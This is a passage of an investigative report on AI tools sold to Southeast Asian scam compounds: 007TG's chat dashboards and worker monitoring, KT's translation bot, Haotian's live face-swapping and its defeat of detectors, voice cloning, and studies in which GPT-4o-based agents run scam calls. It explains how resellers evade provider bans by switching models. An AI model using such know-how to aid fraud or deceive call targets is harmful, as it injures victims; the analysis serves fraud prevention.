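007TG was a suite of 13 products, some of them made by affiliated companies. Some products ran many social media accounts at once or sent messages in bulk. Others supplied phone numbers, internet addresses and payment cards that hid who was behind the accounts. C4ADS closely examined two of the products, SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, because data on them was available. Its interviews show that scammers in the Philippines used the suite, but don't establish that they used these two tools in particular.

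SCRM Champion brings conversations from 15 platforms, most of them social media, into a single dashboard. An AI assistant writes automated replies and suggests follow-up messages. In 2024 someone apparently connected with 007TG advertised for a freelance engineer to build the program. According to the advertisement, the software would translate text and voice messages and then translate them back, presumably so that the sender could check the result. It would also show whether another user in the same network had already contacted a person, and let users pass contacts to one another. Sales teams have shared customer records like this for decades, but in a compound the same function would support the handover to senior staff that most of Gressel and colleagues' insiders described.

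C4ADS identified the AI models in each product by a different method, and the findings are not equally firm.

| Product | Main function | Models identified | How C4ADS identified them |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translation and role-play during chats | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini | KT's website and a trial copy |
| SCRM Champion | One dashboard for 15 platforms, with automated replies | OpenAI models; others possible | Help pages that list its APIs; the code is encrypted |
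| CloudSeven | Monitoring of workers' computers | Over 20 models and providers | Code in the downloaded program |

The claim that KT's role-play bot runs on GPT-4 is based on the bot's own answer when C4ADS asked it. This is weak evidence because language models often misreport which model they are. The code in CloudSeven is a better source, but it shows only which models the program could call. The reseller's records or the providers' logs would be needed to find out which models it did call, and how often.

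### Watching the workers

007TG marketed CloudSeven as a monitoring system for company offices. Managers could view employees' desktops remotely, take screenshots at random and record working hours, and the product's website promised AI-generated reports on each employee's behaviour. SCRM Champion also recorded conversations and produced performance reports. It advertised sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a text, to track how a target's feelings changed. C4ADS thinks managers probably used such features to check whether workers were on course to meet their quotas. In compounds where missing a quota can lead to a beating, a low score could put a worker in danger.

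In its executive summary, C4ADS attributes the reports on employees to CloudSeven's 20-odd AI models. According to its technical findings, however, a separate file in the program does the monitoring, and C4ADS could not determine which AI models, if any, that file uses. The models might serve only a chat assistant elsewhere in the program. The summary also lists sentiment analysis under CloudSeven, although the body of the report describes it as a feature of SCRM Champion. Managers could certainly buy software that watched workers' screens and was sold as AI, but it is still unproven that a language model has ever graded the work of captive workers.

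KT helps managers monitor workers in a simpler way, and the evidence for this is stronger. It logs every chat and can translate the log into Chinese at any time, so a Chinese-speaking manager can read what a Burmese worker has written to a target in Turkish. Workers can then no longer use a foreign language to hide a warning to a target or a request for help.

### From the model provider to the compound

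Seven links connect an AI developer to a compound that uses one of these products. Companies near the start of the chain know the model and those further along know the user, but neither group knows both.

1. Model provider. OpenAI, Google or another developer runs the model and sets the terms of use, which prohibit illegal activity.
2. API. A software company connects its product to the model, and all its users' requests arrive under the company's account.
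3. Routing layer. The software company can place a program between its product and the models to direct each request. SCRM Champion used Dify, a general-purpose platform on which developers build AI applications. Dify lets them switch between models and combine several calls in one request.
4. Reseller. 007TG or KT adds the dashboard, contact records, translation and monitoring, and sells the result as one product.
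5. Telegram. 007TG ran at least 13 channels there, and the contact pages of all its tools led to them. KT uses a network of channels to advertise its product and demonstrate how it works.
6. Payment. KT accepts payment through Tron, a cryptocurrency network that, according to press reporting cited by C4ADS, carried more than half of the world's illegal crypto activity in 2024. Buyers of 007TG's tools first had to open an account on BitSky, an affiliated social network for cryptocurrency users.
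7. Compound. Workers use the finished program and may never learn which model translates or drafts their messages.

Through such a chain, OpenAI may receive only a request to translate two friendly sentences, sent by a business customer in Singapore or Malaysia. That is harder to recognise as fraud than the full week-long conversations that got past the filters in Gressel and colleagues' tests. The reseller is much better placed to notice the fraud, because its product holds the chats, the contact records and the workers' accounts together, but it also has the strongest financial reason to ignore it.

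### What a ban by one provider achieves

If OpenAI closes the API account of a reseller with several suppliers, the reseller can send its customers' requests to a different model, and the workers may notice only a slight difference in how the replies read. C4ADS notes that CloudSeven's users could choose a specific model and version, and could easily switch if they lost access to one.

C4ADS lists 20 names from CloudSeven's code. Most are models or their developers, such as Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral. Others, including Microsoft's Azure and the American company Fireworks, are services that host models from several developers. A product connected to both can switch to another model or reach the same model through another service. If OpenAI closed a reseller's account, for example, the reseller might still reach OpenAI's models through Azure until Microsoft also acted. The list also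 includes open-weight models such as Llama, which the reseller could get from many hosting companies.

007TG may still have been less prepared than the long list in the code suggests. Each commercial route needs a paid account, and the code does not show how many accounts 007TG held. Some ready-made chat components also come with connections to dozens of providers, and CloudSeven's makers may have copied one without planning for bans. Even then, the connections would have let them switch quickly when they needed to.

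KT looks more exposed. If its role-play bot runs on GPT-4, a ban by OpenAI would disable the bot until KT's developers connected another model. Translation, the function Koorimannil's work depended on most, would continue with little disruption because KT has three other translation services.

Providers could disrupt these resellers more if they acted together, and C4ADS recommends identity checks for API customers and a standard system for reporting abuse. It also suggests that translation companies monitor the volume and origin of requests for signs of scam operations. This would probably catch some careless resellers, but legitimate businesses, such as a customer-service contractor in Manila, also send many translation requests from Southeast Asia. A company could use volume to decide which customers to investigate, but it would need other evidence before cutting one off.

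### HiSeven, Alibaba Cloud and the company that isn't registered

A Malaysian founded 007TG in 2017, and by late 2025 it had branches in eight countries. C4ADS found no company called 007TG in the places where 007TG appeared to operate, and concluded that it was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing and digital media company registered in Singapore that described itself as an information technology firm. HiSeven had offices in Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and did not publicly disclose a connection to 007TG.

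The evidence for the connection is good. The same names appear in the registration records of both groups' websites, and HiSeven had the same chief executive as BitSky, through which customers bought 007TG's tools. In July 2025 a page at a HiSeven web address advertised the 007TG suite, and all the page's links led to 007TG's accounts on Telegram and WhatsApp. By October the same address required a login and described its owner as a property developer. HiSeven's Malaysian branch remained the registered contact for CloudSeven's website until December.

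As a respectable public company, HiSeven could make deals that an anonymous Telegram seller could not. It signed a memorandum of understanding in Kuala Lumpur with Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of the Chinese group Alibaba. C4ADS dates the agreement to 2024 and reports that Alibaba Cloud supplied HiSeven with AI-driven cloud services under it. Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace also listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, and an ordinary business that found them there would have had little reason for suspicion. C4ADS does not allege that Alibaba Cloud knew about the scam operators, and it states that naming a company does not imply that the company broke the law.

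KT is much harder to trace. Its advertising names a Singapore company, KT Technology, but C4ADS could not find it in Singapore's corporate register. The contact numbers on KT's websites are in Hong Kong. At least six near-identical sites advertise the product with testimonials that use portraits from unrelated LinkedIn profiles, and the same face appears under different names. The program's file properties name the makers of the free development tools KT used rather than anyone from KT, though C4ADS allows that the developers may have forgotten to change this default. The missing registration and the invented customers are harder to explain as oversights.

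Both products also have legitimate uses. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* acknowledges this, and most of their functions exist in ordinary sales software. Some sellers of real goods send spam, so they would also pay to avoid platform bans. C4ADS writes in the full report's summary that the companies' marketing operations "target criminals", but its web page for the report has "likely target criminals". The more cautious version fits the evidence better. The difference would matter in court, where a prosecutor would have to address what the sellers knew about their customers.

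### The shutdown of December 2025

In December 2025, 007TG announced that it was closing after hackers had compromised its servers and it could not restore normal service. HiSeven began taking down its websites the same month, and both deleted their Telegram channels. C4ADS could not establish why, and mentions police attention as a possible reason other than the hack. Public trading on Tudou Guarantee, a large guarantee marketplace on Telegram, effectively stopped around the same time. Despite the similar names, C4ADS found no direct link between 007TG and Tudou.

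After the closure, C4ADS found pages advertising 007TG and SCRM Champion that sent visitors to the website of another tool, Haiwang SCRM. Chinese authorities had seized that website in late 2025 and replaced it with a report on their investigation. They determined that a criminal group had built the platform illegally, and cited the articles of China's criminal law on computer intrusion, computer sabotage and fraud.

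The redirecting pages belonged to a third marketing site with nearly the same layout as 007TG's old website, and they do not prove that 007TG sent its customers to Haiwang. Logs that the authorities published show that the people behind Haiwang had exchanged messages with 007TG's Telegram bots and had access to SCRM Champion's administration page. They had also probably tried to knock the platform offline by flooding it with traffic. C4ADS takes the connection as a sign that criminal groups under investigation in China may have dealt with 007TG. But people who attack a platform are more likely to be rivals or extortionists than partners. If so, the logs lend some support to 007TG's story about hackers, and the seizure of Haiwang may have had nothing to do with 007TG's decision to close.

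Whatever its cause, the closure removed 13 products at once, which no single model provider could have done with a ban. Replacements were easy to find. By 12 December, another software product's blog was advising 007TG's former customers on how to choose a safer alternative. *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*, an article on the fraud-prevention blog Frank on Fraud, describes Chinese-language advertisements that offered scam bosses GPT-4 translation and automatic replies based on the chat history, much the same functions that KT and SCRM Champion sold.

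### The buyers' takings and the AI companies' replies

At AP's request, TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, analysed the wallets of scammers who had bought the tools and found that the scammers had taken in tens of millions of dollars. According to the AI Incident Database, wallet records tie 007TG to at least four scam networks that together received at least $75 million. It is unknown how much of this money the software helped to earn. The same networks might have taken nearly as much with ordinary translation tools and more staff.

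Even if the four networks had received all $75 million in one year, it would equal about a tenth of one percent of USIP's $63.9 billion estimate for the industry in 2023. Investigators can trace payments only from buyers whose wallets they can identify, so the real total is probably higher. Nobody has counted how many compounds used either product.

AP found no evidence that the American companies whose technology the compounds used had broken the law, but it questioned how vigorously they enforced their own terms. It criticized AI developers, Starlink and the internet carriers that connect the compounds. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications scholar at Penn State University, told the agency that companies have little reason to spend money preventing scams when helping scammers costs them nothing.

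OpenAI and Google replied that they have robust programs to disrupt scammers. OpenAI also used AP's information to identify and ban three accounts that had been using its models to support online scams, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed them or had not yet reached them. It is unclear from AP's report of the reply whether the accounts belonged to resellers or individual users. If one was KT's API account, the ban may have interrupted service for every compound that used the role-play bot. If all three were ordinary chatbot accounts, the bans probably delayed a few workers by an afternoon.

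## Haotian AI: live face-swapping built on a free model

Haotian AI sells software that changes a caller's face during a live video call. The software runs on the buyer's own computer and uses a face-swap model that anyone can download, so the model's developer has no account to close. KT and 007TG, by contrast, connected workers to language models on other companies' servers, where the provider could at least close an account. The most complete report on Haotian is 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (May 2026), for which reporter Joseph Cox bought and tried the software.

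### Why fraudsters needed a video call

A chatbot can help a worker write like a Texas cattle rancher, but it can't help when the target asks to see the rancher. Fraudsters used to say that their camera was broken, according to Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026). They risk little with that excuse in the first days, but by the time a target asks for a call, they have usually put weeks of work into the friendship and have much more to lose. Some targets want to meet the person they have fallen for, and others want to check that the investment is genuine, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026). Refusing the call gives both groups a reason to stop.

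Haotian advertised its software to scam bosses as the remedy for chats that lacked authenticity and trust. In a Telegram message quoted in Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, the company wrote, "After all, how could such a beautiful girl lie, right?"

By 2025 such calls had become ordinary, and insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described them as part of the work. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* claims that most romance-baiting call centres use Haotian, but gives no count. The claim is doubtful, because the Vietnamese anti-scam group Chong Lua Dao told 404 Media that compounds use a mixture of free programs, their own tools and outside contractors.

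Romance fraudsters also use live swaps to impersonate famous people. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes a fraud that used the likeness of Dubai's crown prince, whose face many targets would already know. It is unclear whether a compound was involved.

### How a live swap works

A face swap keeps the original body and background, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*. *Swapped Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment* (2019) describes the conventional steps. A program finds the face in the picture, works out which way the head is turned and where landmarks such as the eyes and mouth lie, fits the new face to that pose, and blends the edges into the surrounding skin. Newer programs use a neural network to generate the new face with the performer's expression, so the swapped face can smile and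 blink.

A fraudster making a recorded video can take as long as necessary and discard bad results, but in a live call the computer has to repeat every step for each frame. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds per frame, so the software needs a powerful graphics card. The calling app receives the altered picture instead of the webcam's and transmits it like any other.

The most refined face-swapping method trains a model on many photographs of both people, so every new pair takes more time and computing power. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) note in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that fraudsters favour zero-shot swapping, in which a model already trained to swap faces can apply a new one without further training. The result is less polished, but changing faces quickly probably matters more to a compound that runs many personas and discards them when platforms close the accounts.

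### 404 Media's purchase

Cox wrote to Haotian on Telegram through Google Translate. For weeks the sellers asked whether his computer was powerful enough and then fell silent. In March 2026 they became more responsive, but they still wanted screenshots proving his machine was suitable. They essentially required a good gaming computer with a high-end Nvidia graphics card.

Haotian charged $1,998 a year for the software and another $498 for a custom face, payable in Tether, a dollar stablecoin. The total of $2,496 is about a quarter of the $9,500 that the Thai survivor in OHCHR's report had to bring in each day, so the price is unlikely to deter many compounds.

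Haotian handled installation itself, and its technician asked Cox for remote control of the computer. Cox did not want people with criminal ties to have access to his newsroom's machines, so he turned to Tom Cross, head of threat research at the security firm GetReal Security, who lent a computer and watched. Within minutes the technician had switched off the firewall and other Windows protections, installed the software and logged in. Scam operators who accept this service give a stranger access to an unprotected computer that may hold victims' details, so they probably cannot install the software themselves.

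For the custom face, Cox sent nine selfies, some with glasses on to see whether Haotian would object. The face was ready the same day. Cross tried it first, in a dimly lit hotel room, and the result was poor. Cox could make out his own eyes and stubble, but the face looked stretched over Cross's, which has a different shape. Ian McGrew, a product manager at the same firm, then tried it on a gaming laptop in a Starbucks, using the public Wi-Fi. McGrew's face is closer in shape to Cox's, and this time Cox saw a version of himself raise an eyebrow, smile and wave.

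Haotian's support staff had told Cox that the software changes only the facial features, so the performer's face needs to have roughly the right shape. The two trials fit that explanation but don't prove it, since Cross also had worse light. Neither trial tested the software on an unsuspecting viewer. Cox was an unusually demanding judge because he was looking at his own face, knew it was fake, and was looking for mistakes. A victim who has waited weeks for the call and has seen the persona only in photographs would probably accept a much less convincing fake.

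The face swap held up when McGrew pinched his cheek and covered his nose, but the picture warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face. The eyes bulged when he brought his fingers close to them.

Haotian also offers its product for uses beyond romance scams. While helping Cox, its staff sent him a screenshot of a WhatsApp call that displayed the logo of the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC. The department had warned the public in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video, but told 404 Media that it had no reports of scammers using deepfakes. Some compounds have built fake police offices, with flags and uniforms, for video calls of this kind. In April 2026 Haotian announced a service for defeating the selfie checks that companies use to verify new customers. Its promotional clip appears to show a successful attempt, but that is weak evidence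 that the service works against a real bank.

### The people called "AI models"

Face-swapping needs a performer with a suitable face, so recruiters hire people they call "AI models". When a target wants a call, the performer takes over from the chat worker and appears on camera while the software gives them the persona's face. According to Malwarebytes, WIRED reported in March 2026 that advertisements for compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos describe around a hundred live calls a day. In a 12-hour shift, that would leave about seven minutes for each call. Short calls help the scammers because a target has less time to notice a flaw or think of a test.

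Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that investigates trafficking, found a pitch from a 24-year-old Uzbek woman who called herself Angel. She claimed to speak four languages and have a year's experience, and she asked for $7,000 a month. That is $84,000 a year, more than 30 times the price of Haotian's software with a custom face. It is unknown whether anyone paid her that much.

Performers also move between employers. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a Telegram channel where hundreds of men and women post videos of themselves for scam bosses to consider. The blogger recognised one woman whom fraudsters had used two months earlier to try to scam his mother.

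Some models may do this work voluntarily, as such advertisements suggest. But Inc. reports that a victim told WIRED it was hard to tell which models were there by choice, because the bosses beat and sexually harassed them. Even a woman who asked for $7,000 may be unable to leave once she arrives.

Compounds recruit performers partly because the software cannot supply the body, the gestures or the conversation. The performer must also resemble the persona in build and face shape, which rules out most of the workers in a typing room. But compounds would probably hire performers even if the swap were perfect, because an exhausted captive who fears a beating has difficulty charming a stranger on camera. Malwarebytes gives this as the reason chat workers hand over the call.

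Some fraudsters use real people instead of face-swapping software. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes an advertisement for "real-life models" who will make video calls, pass identity checks and meet targets in person. Because their faces are real, asking them to hold spread fingers in front of the face would reveal nothing. Newer video models may also eventually reduce demand for face-swapping. Huxiu describes some that generate a whole moving character from one photograph, with nobody in front of the camera, but it gives no example of a compound using one.

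### A free model and a paid technician

Cross also examined the program's files and found that it combines several popular AI libraries to select a face, swap it and refine the result. The swap relies at least partly on inswapper, an open-weight face-swap model from the company InsightFace. Inswapper is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and is built into many free face-swapping programs.

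InsightFace told 404 Media that it releases the models for research and academic purposes only, and that criminal use of the kind Haotian sells violates the licence. InsightFace formally vets companies that want to use its technology commercially. It also acknowledged that it cannot control what anonymous people do with its research code after publication.

The reply accurately describes the licence and how little it can do. A respectable firm obeys its terms because InsightFace could sue. Haotian sells anonymously over Telegram for cryptocurrency, so InsightFace would first have to find out whom to sue. The vetting therefore stops only companies that ask for permission.

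If the model is free, the $1,998 must mostly pay for something else. 404 Media concluded that it pays for technical support, and Cox's experience supports this. Haotian's staff checked the hardware, installed the program, demonstrated it on a call, opened a private support group for him and explained how to use the program with his chosen apps. The software also updated itself. A gang can rent it instead of having a competent programmer assemble something similar from free parts.

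It is less clear what the $498 for a custom face pays for. Inswapper needs no training on a new person, and the same-day delivery suggests that Haotian did little work. But Cross's examination did not settle whether Haotian does additional training, and 404 Media did not compare Haotian's result with the free version's, so Haotian may have improved the model as well as packaged it.

*Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by the French security company TEHTRIS, reproduces an advertisement for live face-swapping at a special price of 1,280 Tether tokens (about $1,280), with installation on the customer's premises in Phnom Penh. Chong Lua Dao gave 404 Media a video that appears to show Haotian's staff doing such an installation in an office building there. Offering installation in person suggests that Haotian has many customers nearby.

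TEHTRIS also describes Haotian chatbots that could run entire romance frauds, so gangs would not need to recruit operators. This part of its report deserves less weight because it relies largely on Haotian's promotion and on diagrams that TEHTRIS reconstructed from Telegram groups. None of the 145 insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described a model that conducted a whole friendship.

Haotian is more vulnerable to enforcement than the model it uses because its customers rely on its support. InsightFace cannot recall inswapper, but the program Haotian installs needs a login and updates from Haotian. If police seized its servers or arrested its technicians, customers might lose the service, and those who paid because they lacked the skills would have trouble replacing it themselves. They could still go to a competitor. 404 Media found three comparable products, one at a similar price,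 and Huxiu cites a UNODC count of more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to scam groups on Telegram.

### Who paid, and through whom

Cox gave Haotian's payment wallet address to Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, which found that more than $4 million had flowed into Haotian's wallets since October 2023. That would pay for about 2,000 yearly licences at $1,998 each. The number of buyers could be lower, because customers may have renewed or bought custom faces, or higher, because the price used to be lower and Chainalysis can count only the wallets it has identified.

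Two thousand licences may be enough for a large share of the compounds, even though their workforce is in the hundreds of thousands. Only performers need the software, and one performer who takes a hundred calls a day can serve many chat workers.

Chainalysis also found heavy traffic between Haotian's wallets and HuionePay, part of the Cambodian group Huione, as well as money launderers and Chinese-language sellers of translation and image-editing services. TEHTRIS traced sales through Huione's guarantee marketplace, which offers escrow. This matters because scam bosses can hardly sue a software seller who cheats them. These links place Haotian among the compounds' regular suppliers, though they do not show which gangs bought the software or what they earned with it.

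Haotian's own messages are the best evidence that it knows who its customers are, and a prosecution would depend on such evidence. When 404 Media sent detailed questions, Haotian's representative replied "OK" in Chinese.

### Detectors and the hand test

A June 2025 study tested whether Xception, a neural network long used as a standard deepfake detector, could recognise Haotian's fakes. Xception classified 89.1 percent of the control samples correctly but labelled nearly all the Haotian samples as real. Charles Fross, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media that the product's handling of facial and body movement was frighteningly convincing.

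Xception's result probably reflects a weakness of detectors more than any special quality in Haotian's product. A detector learns the traces that particular programs leave in its training examples, and may miss fakes with different traces. *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?* (2025) found that detectors did little better than random guessing on real-world face swaps, and that common edits after the swap made them perform much worse. Haotian's program refines the face after swapping it, which may erase some of the traces that Xception relies on.

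Newer detectors have the same difficulty. Pirogov and Artemev assembled more than 500,000 images meant to resemble real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors they tried had an AUC above 60 percent. AUC is the chance that a detector will rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a system that tracks where the person on screen looks during a live conversation, which a still image cannot show. The system was right 82 percent of the time on average. The approach is promising because refining the image does not make the performer's gaze natural. But the researchers tested it on their own recordings, and customers would soon ignore warnings from a calling service that misjudged 18 percent of calls.

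Cox asked the companies whose apps Haotian supports what they were doing about it. Zoom said it would add a built-in detector in the summer of 2026. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, did not answer directly but pointed to the accounts it had removed. Microsoft, TikTok and Google made no statement. WhatsApp encrypts calls between the two phones, so Meta cannot inspect the video on its servers, and a detector would have to run on the target's device. Such products are beginning to appear, and Biometric Update's *New deepfake detection product launches reflect expanding market* reports that the fraud-prevention firm Scam.ai has developed one with the chipmaker Qualcomm.

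For now, many people rely on simple tests to spot a swapped face. According to Frank on Fraud, Hong Kong police advised people to ask a caller to wave a hand in front of the face, and Haotian then advertised faces that stayed intact when the performer covered or pinched them. By the spring of 2026, a closed hand no longer gave McGrew away, but spread fingers still did. Although a visible glitch is good evidence of a fake, passing these tests does little to show that a caller is genuine, and the next update may fix the problem with fingers too. Targets would be safer treating any investment tip from someone they have met only online as suspect, however convincing the face.

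### Telegram's removal of the main channel

In December 2025 WIRED published an article about Haotian and asked Telegram for comment. Haotian's main Telegram channel then disappeared. Telegram most likely removed it, though Haotian could have taken it down itself to escape attention.

Haotian kept selling on Telegram. Cox reached the company through another account there, and in the spring of 2026 its staff sold him the software, supported him and announced new products. The wallet he paid had received its first traced money on 6 January, within weeks of the channel's disappearance. It had handled over $253,000 by the time Chainalysis examined it, probably between half and two thirds of Haotian's average monthly rate since 2023. Losing the channel may have reduced sales, but it is equally possible that customers were also paying into other wallets, since TEHTRIS found that Haotian changed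 its addresses often.

Haotian could withstand the loss because little of its business depended on one channel. According to TEHTRIS, Haotian already had separate customer service groups, sales staff with their own accounts, and an apparent sister brand with the same kind of product. New customers may have had more trouble finding Haotian after December, but existing customers already had their support groups.

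Telegram did even less about the recruitment of performers. WIRED reported about two dozen channels to the company, which removed none of them, according to Inc. Telegram told WIRED that it forbids scam content but must judge such posts case by case, because people can have legitimate reasons to offer their likeness. That is a fair answer for a single advertisement from an actor or a model, but much less convincing for a channel of the kind Frank on Fraud found, where hundreds of applicants address scam bosses directly.

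## Voice cloning: what is documented and what is only alleged

A face swap does not change the performer's voice, so a man who wears a woman's face on a call still sounds like a man. Voice software can fix that, and it can also imitate a particular person, which is useful in an older fraud where a caller poses as a relative in trouble. UN and Interpol officials list voice cloning among the scam compounds' tools, but there is much less public evidence for it than for chatbots and face swaps.

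### Cloning, conversion and three seconds of audio

Text-to-speech software reads typed text aloud in a synthetic voice, and voice cloning does this in a particular person's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps. An encoder condenses a recording of the person into a list of numbers that represents their voice. A model uses those numbers and the text to predict how the speech should sound, and a last component turns the prediction into audio. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It separates the words from the speaker's pitch and timbre, then rebuilds the same words with another person's pitch and timbre. If the software is fast enough, a caller can talk live in someone else's voice.

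For a compound, the choice between text-to-speech and voice conversion depends on language. A worker in Myanmar who speaks no Italian can type a message, have a program translate it and have a cloned voice read it out. He cannot use voice conversion, because he would have to speak Italian himself. A worker who speaks some Italian would probably still have an accent after conversion, which does not reliably replace accents.

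At least two current models can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, less than most voicemail greetings contain, according to their developers. Alibaba's Qwen team released one of them, Qwen3-TTS, in January 2026. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) also states that it can start producing sound in 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a conversation. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the other, from the French company Mistral, in *Voxtral TTS*.

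A short voice sample does not guarantee a good imitation in every situation. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning models on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model did. Qwen3-TTS was the easiest to understand but trailed on rhythm and intonation. A clone that reads a sentence convincingly may therefore be less convincing when imitating a sobbing daughter.

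Even so, listeners are poor at recognizing synthetic voices. In one experiment that Sun, Yang and Lyu review, people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 short scam-call openings, half of them synthetic, and classified 37.5 percent correctly. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that particular clips misled most listeners. The clips used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, which were stock voices that did not imitate anyone, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices.

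### What police and prosecutors have found

The best-documented criminal use comes from Taiwan. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance fraud that had run since 2022, taken at least NT$900 million (roughly $30 million) and reached more than 20,000 people. According to Bhatia's *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, the ring employed its own software engineer to build a voice changer and trained it on the voices of 22 female employees. Men in the ring could then sound like women when they phoned victims.

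The ring already had women on its payroll, so the program mainly gave it more callers to choose from. The $30 million is what the whole ring took in over several years, and it is unclear how much of it depended on the altered voices. Bhatia, who writes for a company that sells deepfake detection, argues that the usual test, comparing a suspect voice with a genuine recording, is impossible because the voices belonged to nobody famous. A victim on the phone could not make that comparison, but prosecutors who know the 22 women could presumably record them, although the test would fail if the program blended their voices into a new one. The charges have not yet led to convictions, and no link to a scam compound is known.

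It is also unclear whether the Taipei ring worked across borders. Two police operations against rings that certainly did so involved other AI tools:

- In May 2026, Malaysian police arrested 35 Chinese nationals who ran a fake-job scam against Spanish victims from a luxury bungalow in Johor. OECD's *Malaysian Police Bust AI-Powered Scam Syndicate Targeting Spain* (2026) describes AI voice translation, which lets a caller speak another language but need not imitate anyone.
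- In early 2025, Hong Kong police arrested 31 people over two scam centres that sought targets in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, as the South China Morning Post reported. They had arrested 27 members of another ring the previous October. Police described deepfakes of attractive women in these investigations, but not cloned voices.

In a much older cross-border case, from 2019, a British energy company transferred $243,000 after a caller used a cloned voice to imitate the chief executive of its parent company. This account comes from press reports, not a trial. None of these cases shows voice cloning being used inside a compound.

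Family-emergency calls are harder to classify. The Star (2024) reported in February that a mother in Noida, near Delhi, had received a call in what sounded like her son's voice while he sat studying in front of her. A Delhi police officer said that such cases were not very frequent but rising, and that police were still trying to understand how criminals made the voices. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether such a caller used a clone, because a frightened parent on a bad line may also mistake a human impostor for their child.

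### What survivors and officials report

Survivors have mostly described text tools. Okindo relied on a chatbot and Koorimannil on translation software, and Gressel and colleagues call romance-baiting scams "inherently text-based". A compound that befriends targets in writing has little use for voice tools until a target asks for a call. But survivors' accounts could miss voice tools, because most survivors worked at the typing desks and never saw what the performers or the closing team used.

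Officials have made broader claims. Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reports that Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, mentioned voice cloning among the uses of AI in scam centres. TechRepublic's *Southeast Asia Scam Compounds Turn AI Into a Cybersecurity Threat* (2026) reports that a UNODC brief of September 2025 lists voice cloning among the tools of the region's organised crime groups, and Gil repeats the claim from inside the UN. Interpol and UNODC hear from many police forces, so they may well know of cases that are not public. But neither the officials nor the articles identify a compound, a victim or a seized program, and the statements corroborate one another only weakly because they come from the same two organisations.

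### Where the 1,530 percent comes from

Writers on AI fraud in Asia often repeat that deepfake incidents in the Asia-Pacific region rose by 1,530 percent. The figure comes from *APAC Deepfake Incidents Surge 1530% in the Past Year* (2023), a press release by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. Sumsub compared the deepfakes it detected in 2022 and 2023 among people its clients were verifying. Cryptocurrency firms accounted for 88 percent of the 2023 cases worldwide.

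The figure therefore measures attempts to get past companies' identity checks, not deceptive calls to victims, and the press release does not mention voices. Such attempts matter to scam operations, which need accounts to move money, but many other criminals want false accounts too.

A rise of 1,530 percent means about 16 times as many cases, but Sumsub did not publish the counts. An increase from 10 cases to 163 would give the same percentage as one from 1,000 to 16,300. New clients or a better detector could also raise the total without any change in crime. North America's rise was even larger, at 1,740 percent. A year later, Sumsub (2024) reported a further increase of 194 percent for Asia-Pacific. Sumsub's *Fraud Surges in APAC's Fastest-Growing Industries* (2025) reports rises of 1,500 percent for Singapore and 1,900 percent for Hong Kong. These figures suggest that Sumsub is finding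 more deepfakes, but they do not measure voice fraud by organised crime.

### Can a machine make the whole call?

In all the cases above, a person could have done the talking while software changed or translated the voice. Researchers have tested systems that also decide what to say. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, September 2024) presented ViKing, which connected an OpenAI language model to speech recognition, a stock synthetic voice and a telephone service. ("Vishing" is fraud by phone call.) The system called 240 volunteers playing employees of an invented company who had access to both sensitive and harmless information.

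ViKing obtained sensitive information from 52 percent of the volunteers. The rate was 77 percent among those given no warning about such calls and 33 percent among those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The volunteers had no money or secrets of their own at stake, and people in a role-play tend to play along, so real victims would probably disclose less. The effect of the warnings is more credible because the volunteers in every group were role-playing.

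The next month, Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether a voice agent could carry out the theft itself (*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, 2024). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a web browser and had it try five scams, including stealing logins and moving money out of a bank account. They played victims who believed everything, and ran each scam five times. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36 percent. Many of the failures came from misheard words, such as passwords.

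Fang and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion, so their 36 percent cannot be compared with ViKing's 52 percent. Five attempts per scam are also too few to show which scams the agents perform best. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors would very likely make fewer mistakes.

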